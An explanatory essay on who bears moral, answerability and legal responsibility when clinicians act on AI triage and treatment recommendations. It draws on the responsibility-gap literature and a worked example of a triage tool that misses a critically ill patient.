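# Clinician responsibility for triage and treatment decisions supported by AI

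## What responsibility means and where AI enters the decision

Hospitals use software to estimate how ill a patient is, how soon someone should see them and which treatment is likely to help. AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk score, ranking or recommendation while a human makes the decision. It can be used for triage, which means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit when staff cannot treat everyone at once. The triage officer sets those priorities in an emergency department, a disaster or a military unit. When a clinician follows software that is wrong and a patient is harmed, people disagree about whether the clinician is responsible, and for what.

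Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs that follows when the body responds abnormally to an infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they still debate the balance between the two. Researchers at Imperial College London built an experimental system, AI Clinician, that analyses 48 features of a patient's electronic record and recommends doses of both for each four-hour window. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe one way it could go wrong. Some of the fluid that a patient loses never enters the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who, as a clinician at the bedside can see, is already waterlogged. The case is hypothetical, because AI Clinician had run only on past records when they wrote. If a busy clinician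 gave the fluid anyway, the clinician would have made the final decision, but would not have chosen what the model measured or calculated the dose.

Writers give roughly four answers to the question of who is responsible for a clinical decision supported by AI. Some hold the clinician fully responsible because the clinician made the final choice. Others see a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for but no human meets the conditions for it. A third group divides responsibility among the clinician, hospital and developer, and a fourth makes it depend on how much control the clinician really had. Part of the disagreement is over what "responsible" means, since a clinician can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

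### Five senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility is the thinnest of them. In the 1940s hospitals routinely put premature babies into oxygen-enriched incubators, and many of the babies went blind. The paediatrician William Silverman estimated, according to an article in the Daily Herald, that oxygen therapy had blinded about 7,000 American babies by 1953. The staff who ran the incubators helped cause that blindness, but it would be odd to blame a nurse working in 1942, because she was giving the standard treatment and had no good reason to expect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry makes the same point with the example of a person who flips a switch and unforeseeably sets off an explosion.

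A person can be responsible for a task before anything has gone right or wrong. A nurse who takes over the triage desk at 8 a.m. is responsible for the queue from that minute. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of how people judge AI-assisted bail decisions, connects this sense of responsibility with being in charge, having the skills for the task and being obliged to see it through. Its participants attributed less of each to AI programs than to human judges and advisors. The study measured opinions about bail decisions, but the idea carries over easily to triage, where a department cannot put a risk score in charge in the way it can a nurse.

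To blame someone is to find fault with them for their past conduct. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, imagines a driver who speeds home to watch a football match and runs someone over. The harm reflects badly on the driver because it shows too little concern for other people's safety. A doctor who misses a burst appendix after skipping an abdominal examination to leave early is open to the same criticism.

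Answerability is the duty and ability to give reasons for a decision to those it affects, and a person can be answerable without being to blame. In Giubilini's example, a doctor fails to spot an early skin cancer, which then becomes untreatable. She owes an explanation whether or not she was careless, because doctors undertake to prevent harm to their patients. This reasoning rests on a test from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, under which a person is answerable for a harm if they causally contributed to it and had an obligation to prevent it. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own owes the family an account of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect to find behind it owes no explanation, on Kiener's view, because they had no obligation to guard against breaking vases. Clinicians have an obligation to prevent harm to almost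 every patient they treat, so, like the lorry driver, they owe an explanation for harm they contribute to even when they are not at fault.

Reasons also have to be given to someone. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens the idea that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, so one must ask who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. A grieving family, a professional body and a court will ask a doctor different questions. Clinicians themselves appear to care a little less about having an AI's output explained when time is short. In the vignette study *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, they rated explainability lower for an emergency triage scenario than for two other scenarios, though still high. These ratings are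 of written cases and may not predict what clinicians would want during a difficult shift.

Legal liability is the duty to compensate for harm or bear a sanction. Medical Protection's *Too much oxygen* describes a later case in which an infant had unnecessarily high blood oxygen levels for four days and nobody referred the child in time for an eye examination. The child went blind, the paediatrician and nursing staff had been negligent, and the claim settled for a substantial sum. The treatment and injury were much the same as in the 1940s, but what doctors could be expected to know had changed. This changed the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same circumstances.

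Habli and colleagues stress that liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns of one such mismatch, in which clinicians are held liable for recommendations they did not sufficiently understand or control in practice. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, also separate causal, moral and legal responsibility, and find that when AI supports a decision, each kind could be attributed to several candidates.

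### The control condition and the epistemic condition

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming or praising someone. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents them as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over the decision or outcome. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or should have known, enough about what they were doing. Influence and knowledge both come in degrees, so Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a minimum threshold of influence and a minimum set of facts or beliefs.

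Each condition excused clinicians long before there was any AI. An article from the University of York gives an ordinary example of control, in which an intensive-care clinician interprets the available data and decides to give more fluids. By contrast, a surgeon who has the first seizure of his life during an operation and cuts an artery causes the injury without controlling his hand, and nobody would reasonably blame him. He would not be excused if he had been having seizures all month and operated anyway. Habli and colleagues include this limit in the condition itself, so a loss of control excuses someone only if recklessness did not cause it.

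Having no alternative may not excuse a person from responsibility. In a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, Jones considers an action, and Black will make him perform it if he wavers. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics have disputed for decades whether the example removes every alternative. If Frankfurt is right, a doctor who denies a patient an operation out of spite is blameworthy even if the hospital would have blocked the operation.

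Mishra's Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, illustrates the epistemic condition with two physicians who fail to cure a patient because neither knows how. The first is excused because nobody has yet discovered the treatment. The second doesn't know it because he paid no attention in medical school when the lecturer covered the disease. His ignorance is his own fault, so it excuses him only partly, if at all.

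Philosophers debate what a clinician must be aware of to be responsible for an action. They have proposed four things: what one is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial does not know what they are doing, and so is unaware of the other three as well. Some philosophers require this awareness to be conscious at the moment of action. Others reply that this would excuse anyone who forgot, such as a babysitter who feeds an infant a food she knows the child is allergic to. Medicine could hardly use the stricter rule, because patients expect clinicians to answer for lapses such as forgetting a drug allergy.

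Judgments of culpable ignorance face a regress. If ignorance is blameworthy only because of an earlier failure to find out, then that failure must be blameworthy too, which again depends on what the person knew at the time. Michael Zimmerman and others trace this chain back to an act that someone did knowing it was wrong. Such acts are rare, so on this argument most ordinary blame for ignorant mistakes has no basis. Mishra prefers to stop the regress with a test of reasonable foreseeability, under which a physician's ignorance is culpable if he should have foreseen the harm, even if he did not. He notes that negligence law uses a similar test, but concedes that this proves little because the law could be morally flawed. He also considers how hard it would have been for the physician to know better. A physician who ignores proper instruction in how to weigh an AI tool's output is culpably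 ignorant, and more so than one who would have had to work out the statistics and the theory of disagreement alone.

Not everyone accepts the two conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith think it is enough that conduct reflects the person's own judgements and attitudes, so they would sometimes blame people for things outside their control. Most writing on medical AI still starts from control and knowledge, because the software seems to weaken both. Habli and colleagues write that clinicians who make the final decision meet both conditions for that choice, but that the choice is "only half of the picture". It drew on a system's interpretation of the data, and the clinicians could neither direct nor fully understand how that system worked.

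### Four forms of support

How much of a decision remains with the clinician depends on what the software does. Intelligent decision support can take over parts of gathering information, analysing it and selecting an action. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) argues that this makes it hard to determine how much the human causally contributed to the outcome. The human's contribution becomes harder to determine as the software does more.

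When the AI provides only information, the screen shows a figure, such as the probability that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, and the clinician must decide what to do. Even then, the AI influences the decision. *Not someone, but something* (2025) observes that AI steers clinicians' attention, and a reassuring number at the top of the record may shorten the examination that follows.

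An AI recommendation is a proposed action, such as AI Clinician's fluid dose, which the clinician at the bedside can refuse or change. Mishra describes a cancer tool that ranks treatments by how long patients survive. If a patient values fewer complications over longer survival, the clinician can use her own experience to reorder the list.

Clinicians have less control over a decision when their options are restricted. If an ordering screen offers three treatments and requires a special request for a fourth, the clinician controls the choice among the three but had no part in making the list. Complexity can have a similar effect even when clinicians are free to change the result. Some programs match kidney patients who have willing but incompatible donors with other such pairs, and Mishra points out that clinicians could not rework a calculation of that size without making the result worse.

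Under delegation with a right to intervene, the software's decision takes effect unless the clinician changes it, whereas a recommendation has no effect until she acts on it. For example, the software places each arrival in the queue, and the order stands unless a nurse alters it. The clinician's part in a bad outcome will therefore usually be an omission. Delegation of this kind is the most automated form of decision support. Giubilini sets aside full automation because no clinician makes the final decision.

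### Structural relations

The form of support is of little help in working out who can change the arrangement. That requires looking at structural relations, meaning the standing arrangements of authority, supervision, workflow and ownership that link clinician, AI system, hospital and developer before the patient arrives.

In one arrangement, the clinician has authority over the system's output and may accept it, override it or ask a colleague instead. But Habli and colleagues note that a clinician cannot directly change the system's internal process once it is under way, or be sure that its conclusions reflect her clinical intentions.

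In the other kind, the institution has power over the clinician. A hospital buys the tool, decides where its output appears in the working day, and sets staffing levels, which determine how much time each patient gets. Supervision among staff also belongs here. In sepsis care, for example, a senior clinician sets the general plan and nurses make the minute-by-minute changes. *Striking the balance* (Hähnel, Pfeiffer and Graßmann, 2024) combines sociology and philosophy to examine how these power relations and areas of responsibility shift once a healthcare organisation uses AI. Developers also have a place in this structure. According to *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, they insist that clinicians make the final decisions and that AI systems merely inform them, which by default leaves the clinician responsible for the outcome. The paper considers this default unjust where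 the system has influenced the clinician's judgement.

A person can have one kind without the other. A nurse may have every right to overrule the software but no say over how many patients are waiting. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* separates authority from accountability because people sometimes have to account for a process they cannot redesign.

### An invented case: the missed patient

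In a hypothetical case, an emergency department receives 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are critically ill. Its triage tool flags 80% of the critically ill patients (its sensitivity) and rates 90% of the others as low risk (its specificity).

| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Rated low risk | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

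Fewer than a third of the flags are correct (40 of 135). Of the 865 patients rated low-risk, 10 are critically ill, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all arrivals. A nurse who accepts every low-risk rating will be right almost 99 times in 100, but she will leave ten critically ill people in the queue and cannot tell from the rating which ten they are.

She has two minutes per patient. When one of the ten comes to her desk, the tool rates the patient as low risk and she accepts the rating. A physician who could change the priority does not revisit it, and the patient deteriorates.

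The tool formally only recommends a rating, but when a nurse has two minutes per patient, the rating tends to stand unless somebody objects, which is close to delegation. The nurse doesn't set the staffing level or the cut-off score. Spending one more minute on each low-risk patient would take over 14 hours of nursing time per 1,000 arrivals. A lower cut-off could catch some of the ten missed patients but would add to the existing 95 false alarms.

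The nurse and the physician each had a task, and both contributed to the delay when the nurse accepted the rating and the physician left it unchanged. The patient's family can ask both of them why. Whether either deserves blame depends on facts that are not in the table. If the patient looked grey and breathless at the desk, the nurse may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence should have led one to reject it. But the patient may have looked like the 855 others. Blame also depends on whether anyone had told the staff that the tool misses one in five critically ill patients, and whether the physician had any reason or time to look again.

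## The view that the clinician remains fully responsible

Defenders of this view accept that AI changes what clinicians know and how they work, but hold that the clinician still answers for the decision. In their view, a doctor who acts on an AI risk score has made her own decision, just as she would have if she had acted on a laboratory report or a colleague's opinion. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* takes this position for nursing. It assigns the responsible use of AI to nurses because AI systems have no human sense of responsibility when harm occurs.

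### Reasonable reliance

Sparrow and Hatherley set out the argument in detail in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019), in reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because nobody could have predicted exactly how it would act.

They reply that even without AI, doctors rarely know for certain what is causing a patient's symptoms, whether a drug will work or how a disease will progress. Suppose an oncologist chooses a treatment, the cancer does not respond and the patient dies. She is still responsible for the treatment decision, but whether anyone should blame her for the death depends on whether the decision made sense given what she could know about the chance of a response.

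Relying on AI is another decision of this kind. A doctor may not know how the software will perform for her patient, but she decides whether to rely on it, and others can later ask whether that was reasonable given the information she had. If it was unreasonable, she is responsible for the harm that followed. Otherwise, she made a sound decision that turned out badly, as the oncologist may have done.

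Sparrow and Hatherley think this reasoning would fail only if the AI had enough agency to be morally responsible for the results of its advice. In 2019 they did not foresee such a system, and their argument depends on that judgement. They suggest thinking of an AI as reliable or fallible in the way that a cancer drug is.

On this comparison, the designer is responsible for the AI's design and performance. The physician and the healthcare institution usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output. When something goes wrong, the question is whether any of them failed in their obligations, and sometimes none did. For example, a patient can have an allergic reaction that no doctor could reasonably have anticipated, and nobody thinks this leaves a gap in responsibility.

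Two accidents from the same paper show how a clinician might fail the test, either by trusting software or by distrusting it. Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave overdoses to six patients, causing serious illness and deaths. Its operators disregarded worrying clinical signs because they had come to trust the machine over their own expertise. Their trust may have been reasonable at first, but the signs were a reason to stop. In the other case, a patient received a 37-fold overdose of antibiotics after staff ignored several computer warnings. Hospital staff see so many irrelevant alerts that they learn to dismiss them.

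The comparison with drugs is weakest on evidence. An oncologist can usually look up how often a drug works and what side effects it has. Sparrow and Hatherley themselves report that most studies comparing AI with clinicians had significant methodological flaws, and that few of the promising results had been clinically validated. They also limit their conclusion to machines that are sufficiently reliable at their task. A doctor who has no error rates for a tool cannot tell whether it is reliable enough, so relying on it is harder to defend than prescribing a drug.

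### Due diligence and the principle of confidence

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reach a similar position by asking what kind of thing can be responsible. In their account, a moral agent must be able to deliberate in the normal way, so that rules and possible sanctions can influence what it does. It must also be aware of its decisions as its own. They think AI systems lack this awareness, however autonomous the systems are. A hospital could suspend, reprogram or stop using a tool that misses cancers to prevent further harm, much as a court may confine a dangerous offender who is too mentally ill to be responsible. But nobody would regard the missed cancer as the tool's own act, so punishing it would communicate nothing.

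Responsibility therefore falls on people. Verdicchio and Perin say that designers, manufacturers, distributors and users all owe due diligence, the care that each must take to assess and control a system's risks. For the doctor, they adapt a legal rule called the principle of confidence, which allows someone taking part in a shared activity to assume that the others are taking proper care. For example, a driver with a green light need not stop to check that drivers on the cross street will obey their red light, and a surgeon need not keep checking the anaesthetist's work. Once there are clear signs that someone is failing in their duty, the driver or surgeon can no longer rely on that assumption and must act to avoid harm.

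A doctor may likewise trust a tool whose designers have tested and certified it. She is responsible if she uses it for a purpose it isn't authorised for or keeps trusting it despite concrete and serious doubts. If its outputs start to differ markedly from what she is used to, she should find out why. Verdicchio and Perin conclude that the doctor takes moral responsibility for the final decision, though not always legal responsibility. They don't think she takes it alone. For one system that analyses brain scans, they list six parties whose errors could each lead to a missed diagnosis, from the company that supplied the scanner to the clinician who reads the result.

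They acknowledge a difficulty with the rule. A doctor will notice signs of error only if she examines the output, but the principle of confidence was supposed to spare her constant checking. They also consider confidence imprudent when a system is opaque, meaning that its users cannot follow how it reached its output, and they suggest that the doctor then make her diagnosis independently. This would protect patients from blind trust, but it would give up much of the time a tool could save, and a nurse with two minutes per patient could not do it.

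### Tigard's argument that there is no gap

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility, in medicine or anywhere else. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning. If we can trace a harm to people, those people are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and machines are not fit to take blame, there is still no gap, because nobody is a fitting target for blame and it was a mistake to demand a culprit.

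Tigard also does not think that opacity excuses the people who use AI. As Giubilini explains the argument, users help cause the result and should weigh a system's opacity before deciding to use it. Human decisions are often opaque too. A doctor with an implicit bias may not know why she took one patient's pain less seriously than another's, but we still ask her for reasons.

*Find the Gap* agrees that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control. If that were enough to remove responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything. But the article objects that Tigard never clearly explains what justifies holding people responsible. It turns to the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify the practice on the grounds that being asked to answer for things helps people become more responsible. On this reasoning, a department has grounds to ask a nurse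 why she accepted a wrong rating even if nobody could have expected her to catch it, since the question may lead her to check the next one more carefully.

Tigard proposes responding to harm by taking measures towards designers, programmers or users, or by changing how we deal with the technology in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* makes a more practical objection, questioning how measures against designers could track the harm due to the neural network. It adds that debugging a faulty network does not control the risk of developers releasing unsafe products.

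Even if Tigard is right that there is no responsibility gap, it doesn't follow that the clinician is responsible. There would also be no gap if the designer were responsible, or if the harm were simply bad luck. Defenders of full clinician responsibility need a further reason, and they often cite the clinician's authority over the system.

### The argument from supervision

The philosopher Sven Nyholm developed this line of thought in 2018 for self-driving cars and military robots. He accepted that such machines have fairly sophisticated agency, but denied that they act on their own. People start, supervise and manage them, so he described their behaviour as part of a collaboration in which humans are in charge. He concluded that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists had feared.

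The same reasoning applies in a hospital, where the organisation's structure puts the software under someone's authority. A consultant answers for her team's care even when a junior doctor wrote the prescription, because she assigned the work and could have stepped in. The junior doctor is also responsible. Software cannot be responsible, so when it does the junior doctor's work, the people in charge bear all of the responsibility.

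Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which Verdicchio and Perin discuss, a person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. In a hospital, these powers may belong to different people. A triage nurse can override one patient's rating, but usually only the hospital can withdraw the tool, and perhaps only the developer can change the model. If responsibility depends on authority, the nurse is responsible for the rating she let stand, and the hospital for keeping a poor tool in use. The argument comes closest to making the clinician fully responsible when she works alone, like a family doctor who buys an app for her own practice and can remove it herself.

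Supervising AI also takes skill. In *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, Große (2026) recalls a cardiologist telling her during her medical training that she might be among the last generations of students to learn auscultation (listening to the body with a stethoscope) properly, because the cardiologist expected AI to take over more and more of it. A doctor who never learned to recognise a heart murmur would still have the authority to overrule an AI stethoscope, but little basis for deciding when to do so.

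### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

Professional bodies have adopted parts of this view, sometimes as an ethical position and sometimes as a claim about the law. In 2021 the Central Ethics Commission at the German Medical Association stated that doctors must not delegate responsibility and accountability to an AI system. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics* (Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues, 2025), the Commission holds physicians responsible for the entire diagnostic and therapeutic decision, for checking that the system's recommendations are plausible and for having the skills to use it. It expects hospitals to choose suitable systems and train their staff. The statement does not clearly assign several other tasks, including maintaining and auditing the systems and researching how to make them explainable.

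The Commission's rule about delegation is ethical, but Ziethmann and colleagues take it to mean that physicians must also be legally accountable when treatment goes wrong. This goes beyond the rule, because an ethics commission does not decide who is liable. Ziethmann and colleagues also note that the Commission does not hold physicians accountable for every aspect of a system's use.

The US Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. Its 2024 guidance comes close to the reasonable-reliance argument. Under this guidance, physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to give a rationale for following them. The guidance does not govern compensation, but a doctor who ignores it could face questions from her board. The American Medical Association, which does not license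 doctors, adopted a policy on liability in 2019. Under that policy, anyone who requires the use of an AI system should bear the liability if the requirement prevents others from reducing the risk of harm.

For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven physicians from two German hospitals who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. All seven thought that AI should not replace physicians in making clinical decisions. Some argued that physicians should remain responsible because they are legally accountable. This argument is circular if the law holds doctors liable because they are responsible for the decision. Seven interviews are also too few to show what the profession believes, and they were a trial run for a questionnaire.

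Medical writing is often vague about the extent of the clinician's responsibility. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, describes responsibility as "distributed rather than individual" once algorithms, institutions and developers all influence a recommendation. It also places ultimate responsibility with healthcare professionals and their institutions. Both statements can be true, depending on what "ultimate" means. The claim that clinicians remain "fully" responsible is ambiguous in the same way.

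### The missed patient and what "fully" adds

Sparrow and Hatherley's test for the nurse who accepted the missed patient's low-risk rating is whether accepting it was reasonable given what she knew. Only about 1.2% of patients with that rating are critically ill, but that figure isn't enough to decide whether she acted reasonably, because it doesn't show how well she would have done without the tool.

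Suppose that nurses working alone would miss 15 of the 50 critically ill patients and raise about as many false alarms as the tool. The tool misses ten, so accepting its ratings leaves five fewer critically ill people in the queue for every 1,000 arrivals. If nurses working alone would miss only five, accepting the ratings leaves five more in the queue. The nurse cannot tell from her screen which is the case, but the hospital could have found out by testing the tool against its own nurses before introducing it.

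She must still look at the patient, even if the tool is accurate on average. She can no longer rely on the principle of confidence once she can see a concrete sign that the rating is wrong, such as breathlessness. If there was no such sign, it was reasonable for her to rely on the rating. The same test applies to the physician who left the priority unchanged, though he may have had less evidence if he saw only the rating.

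Suppose both of them acted reasonably. Each is responsible for relying on the rating, but neither is to blame for the patient's deterioration. They still owe the family an explanation. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treats our demands for answers as a way of locating responsibility. Here those demands would lead beyond the nurse, who can explain why she trusted the rating but not why the hospital accepted a cut-off score that misses one in five critically ill patients. The family has to take that question to the hospital.

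Giubilini argues that anyone who sees no responsibility gap because doctors remain responsible must mean that doctors are answerable or accountable, not that they are to blame. If an AI tool is better at diagnosis than a doctor, she can explain that she used it for that reason. This explanation may clear her of blame without showing that she owed no explanation. Giubilini does not decide whether AI creates a gap. He thinks the debate shows that people disagree about what doctors owed their patients before AI arrived.

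*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* objects that appeals to existing standards assume what they need to prove. A doctor may have met the standard of care, but that does not show the standard was good enough to justify relying on an opaque system. Giubilini responds by asking what duty the doctor would then have failed to meet. One candidate is a duty to guarantee some minimum rate of correct diagnoses. If meeting that duty took more time and money per patient, he would assign it to the health system and policymakers.

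The claim that the clinician remains "fully" responsible makes most sense if it means that using AI does not reduce her responsibility. She owes the family an explanation just as she would if she had followed a textbook, and she must take as much care in deciding whether to follow the advice. "Fully" cannot mean that she alone is responsible, because Sparrow and Hatherley give the institution a share and Verdicchio and Perin include the designers. But someone else's responsibility need not reduce hers. If two surgeons each forget to check that no swab remains inside a patient, neither can claim to be only half responsible. "Fully" also cannot mean that she is to blame for whatever happens, since reasonable reliance on AI sometimes ends badly.

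### When the clinician has no real choice

The reasonable-reliance argument assumes that clinicians choose whether to rely on AI, but many do not choose their software. A hospital can build a risk score into the triage screen, so that a nurse sees it whether she wants to or not. Sparrow and Hatherley expect the choice to narrow, predicting that physicians will eventually have a moral duty to use AI and will have to defer to a machine wherever it produces better patient outcomes than people doing the same task.

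People who are required to do something are still responsible for how they do it. Surgeons, for example, have to wash their hands and are responsible for doing it properly. Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black also suggests that a nurse who would willingly have followed the rating anyway cannot excuse herself by saying that the hospital required it.

A duty to defer is harder to reconcile with the argument from supervision. If a clinician ought to follow the system because it is right more often than she is, she will seldom have good reason to overrule it, so her power to do so gives her little control. A defender can reply that the system uses only the information it receives. In the sepsis example from Habli and colleagues, the system has an incomplete record and recommends more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. The clinician at the bedside has a reason to overrule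 it even if its results are better than hers on average.

Employers and insurers can also restrict a choice that formally remains with the doctor. Grosser and colleagues interviewed seven physicians, some of whom expected that savings from AI would put them under cost pressure. One imagined that health insurers would push doctors to follow its recommendations. A few said they would question their own competence if the AI's recommendation differed from their own. Most still did not expect to lose clinical autonomy.

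Defenders of the view can answer part of this objection by holding the clinician responsible only for the choices she still has. A nurse who cannot remove the score from her screen may still be able to examine the patient, raise the priority and report a run of bad ratings. She is not responsible for the decision to install the tool. If the hospital penalises her for overriding it, or leaves her no time to do so, she has fewer choices to answer for. A nurse with no warning sign and no spare time hardly chose to rely on the rating. The hospital, however, chose to run triage at two minutes per patient with a tool that misses one in five critically ill patients.

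## The view that AI support leaves a responsibility gap

Sometimes a patient comes to serious harm even though the nurse, the hospital and the developer all acted reasonably. Defenders of full clinician responsibility treat this as bad luck, whereas others see a responsibility gap. Those who see a gap don't all mean the same kind of responsibility. As *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out, some writers in this debate ask whether anyone deserves punishment, while Maximilian Kiener asks who must explain and justify what happened.

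### Machines that learn

The debate began with machines that act without a human deciding each step. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility between a device's user and its maker. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it. For complicated machines, an operating manual tells the operator how the machine will behave. That knowledge gives her control over the machine and makes her responsible for how she uses it.

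No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. He discusses moral and legal responsibility together, so the gap he describes covers both blame and liability.

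Matthias also gives a medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy person who receives a cancer diagnosis can suffer great emotional and financial harm, but Matthias thinks the programmer chose the less dangerous error. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand.

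In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the "trivial solution" of having a pathologist check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The program was meant for places without a pathologist, and he writes that nobody would need the machine if every machine had an expert to check it.

Matthias's argument needs changing to fit AI decision support, which puts a human where he had none. A clinician doesn't have to foresee that the software will recommend a litre of fluid if she can read the recommendation and refuse it. If the developer freezes the model before release, it doesn't learn on the ward. A gap remains only if the clinician can't judge the advice well enough to be responsible for following it. Matthias allows for this when he writes that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or that handles too many variables too fast. But a doctor at the bedside often has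 information that the software lacks.

Matthias also sets a high standard for the knowledge that responsibility requires. Suppose we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He thinks this statistic does not help us decide who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. Sparrow and Hatherley's argument about reasonable reliance depends on this kind of statistical knowledge. Matthias's standard seems too strict for medicine, because an oncologist has only percentages for most of her drugs and so would be responsible for very few of her treatments.

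### Weaker control and weaker knowledge

Habli and colleagues make a version of this argument that applies to AI systems that only give advice. They grant that the clinician meets both conditions for her final choice, but argue that she meets them less fully when the AI interprets the patient's data for her.

Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental sepsis system. Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average blood pressure above 65 mmHg. The developers gave AI Clinician no target pressure and trained it to avoid deaths, so it may recommend a different dose from a doctor working to that target. It also bases each recommendation on the patient's present state and ignores earlier ones, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which would go against usual practice. A doctor who sees a wildly abnormal blood result may suspect a sampling error and ignore it, whereas the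 software may use the number as it is. The developers could not write every such clinical intention into the system, so a clinician who relies on it is relying on an interpretation that may not reflect her own aims.

The clinician also knows less about how the advice came about, because neither designers nor users can follow many of the system's decisions. Habli and colleagues add that best practice in sepsis is unsettled, since doctors treat it differently and opinion has moved from fluids towards vasopressors. This last point adds little support to their argument, because doctors faced the same uncertainty before AI and people still held them responsible for their decisions.

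Habli and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to the clinician puts her in a dilemma. If she works out the treatment herself, the system adds little, but if she accepts the advice blindly, she has even less control and understanding. Matthias's remark about the pathologist made much the same point. But there are quicker ways to check advice than starting again. A doctor who looks for signs of excess fluid before giving the recommended litre neither repeats the calculation nor follows the advice blindly. Her check will identify a patient who already has too much fluid, but not a dose that is slightly too high for reasons nobody can see at the bedside.

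Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody, including the AI system's developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability for its decisions, which are control and knowledge. But a person can have more or less of each, so AI could weaken both and still leave someone with enough to be accountable. Habli and colleagues call for a consensus on how much weakening is morally acceptable.

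On this account, there may be no one to blame for the AI's recommendation. The clinician is still answerable for following it because, according to Habli and colleagues, a patient could reasonably want to know why the clinician did so.

### Four gaps

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a clinician who is much harder to blame. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. The AI system, which has a better record than he does, classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the AI, he would have stood by his own conclusion.

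The system is a black box, meaning that nobody, not even its programmers, can interpret its internal workings. Lang and colleagues list four things we ordinarily expect of clinicians and ask whether anyone can still do them. They rely on the principle that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it ("ought" implies "can"). The last column below relates each gap to the kinds of responsibility that philosophers distinguish.

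| Gap | What we ordinarily expect | What the black box prevents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee mistakes and head them off | People may know the error rate but not which patients the errors will affect | Responsibility for a task |
| Explanatory | Tell the patient how the team reached its advice | Nobody can say how the tool reached its output | Answerability |
| Retrospective accountability | Account for harm and make amends | The clinician could not see the error, and the tool cannot make amends | Blame and a duty of redress |
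| Corrective | Stop the same mistake from happening again | Nobody can find its cause or tell the tool to avoid it | Responsibility for a task, owed partly to the person already harmed |

The corrective gap concerns both past and future patients. In 2012 a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then required staff to complete extra checklists before discharging a patient. In a note on the case, Lang and colleagues argue that the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. They think nobody can make amends in this way with a black box, because nobody can find out what went wrong.

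But a hospital can often prevent an error from recurring without knowing its cause. It could have a second radiologist review every tumour of the kind the software misjudged, much as the New York hospital added checklists. This would protect the next patient, though it would cost money and would not repair the software.

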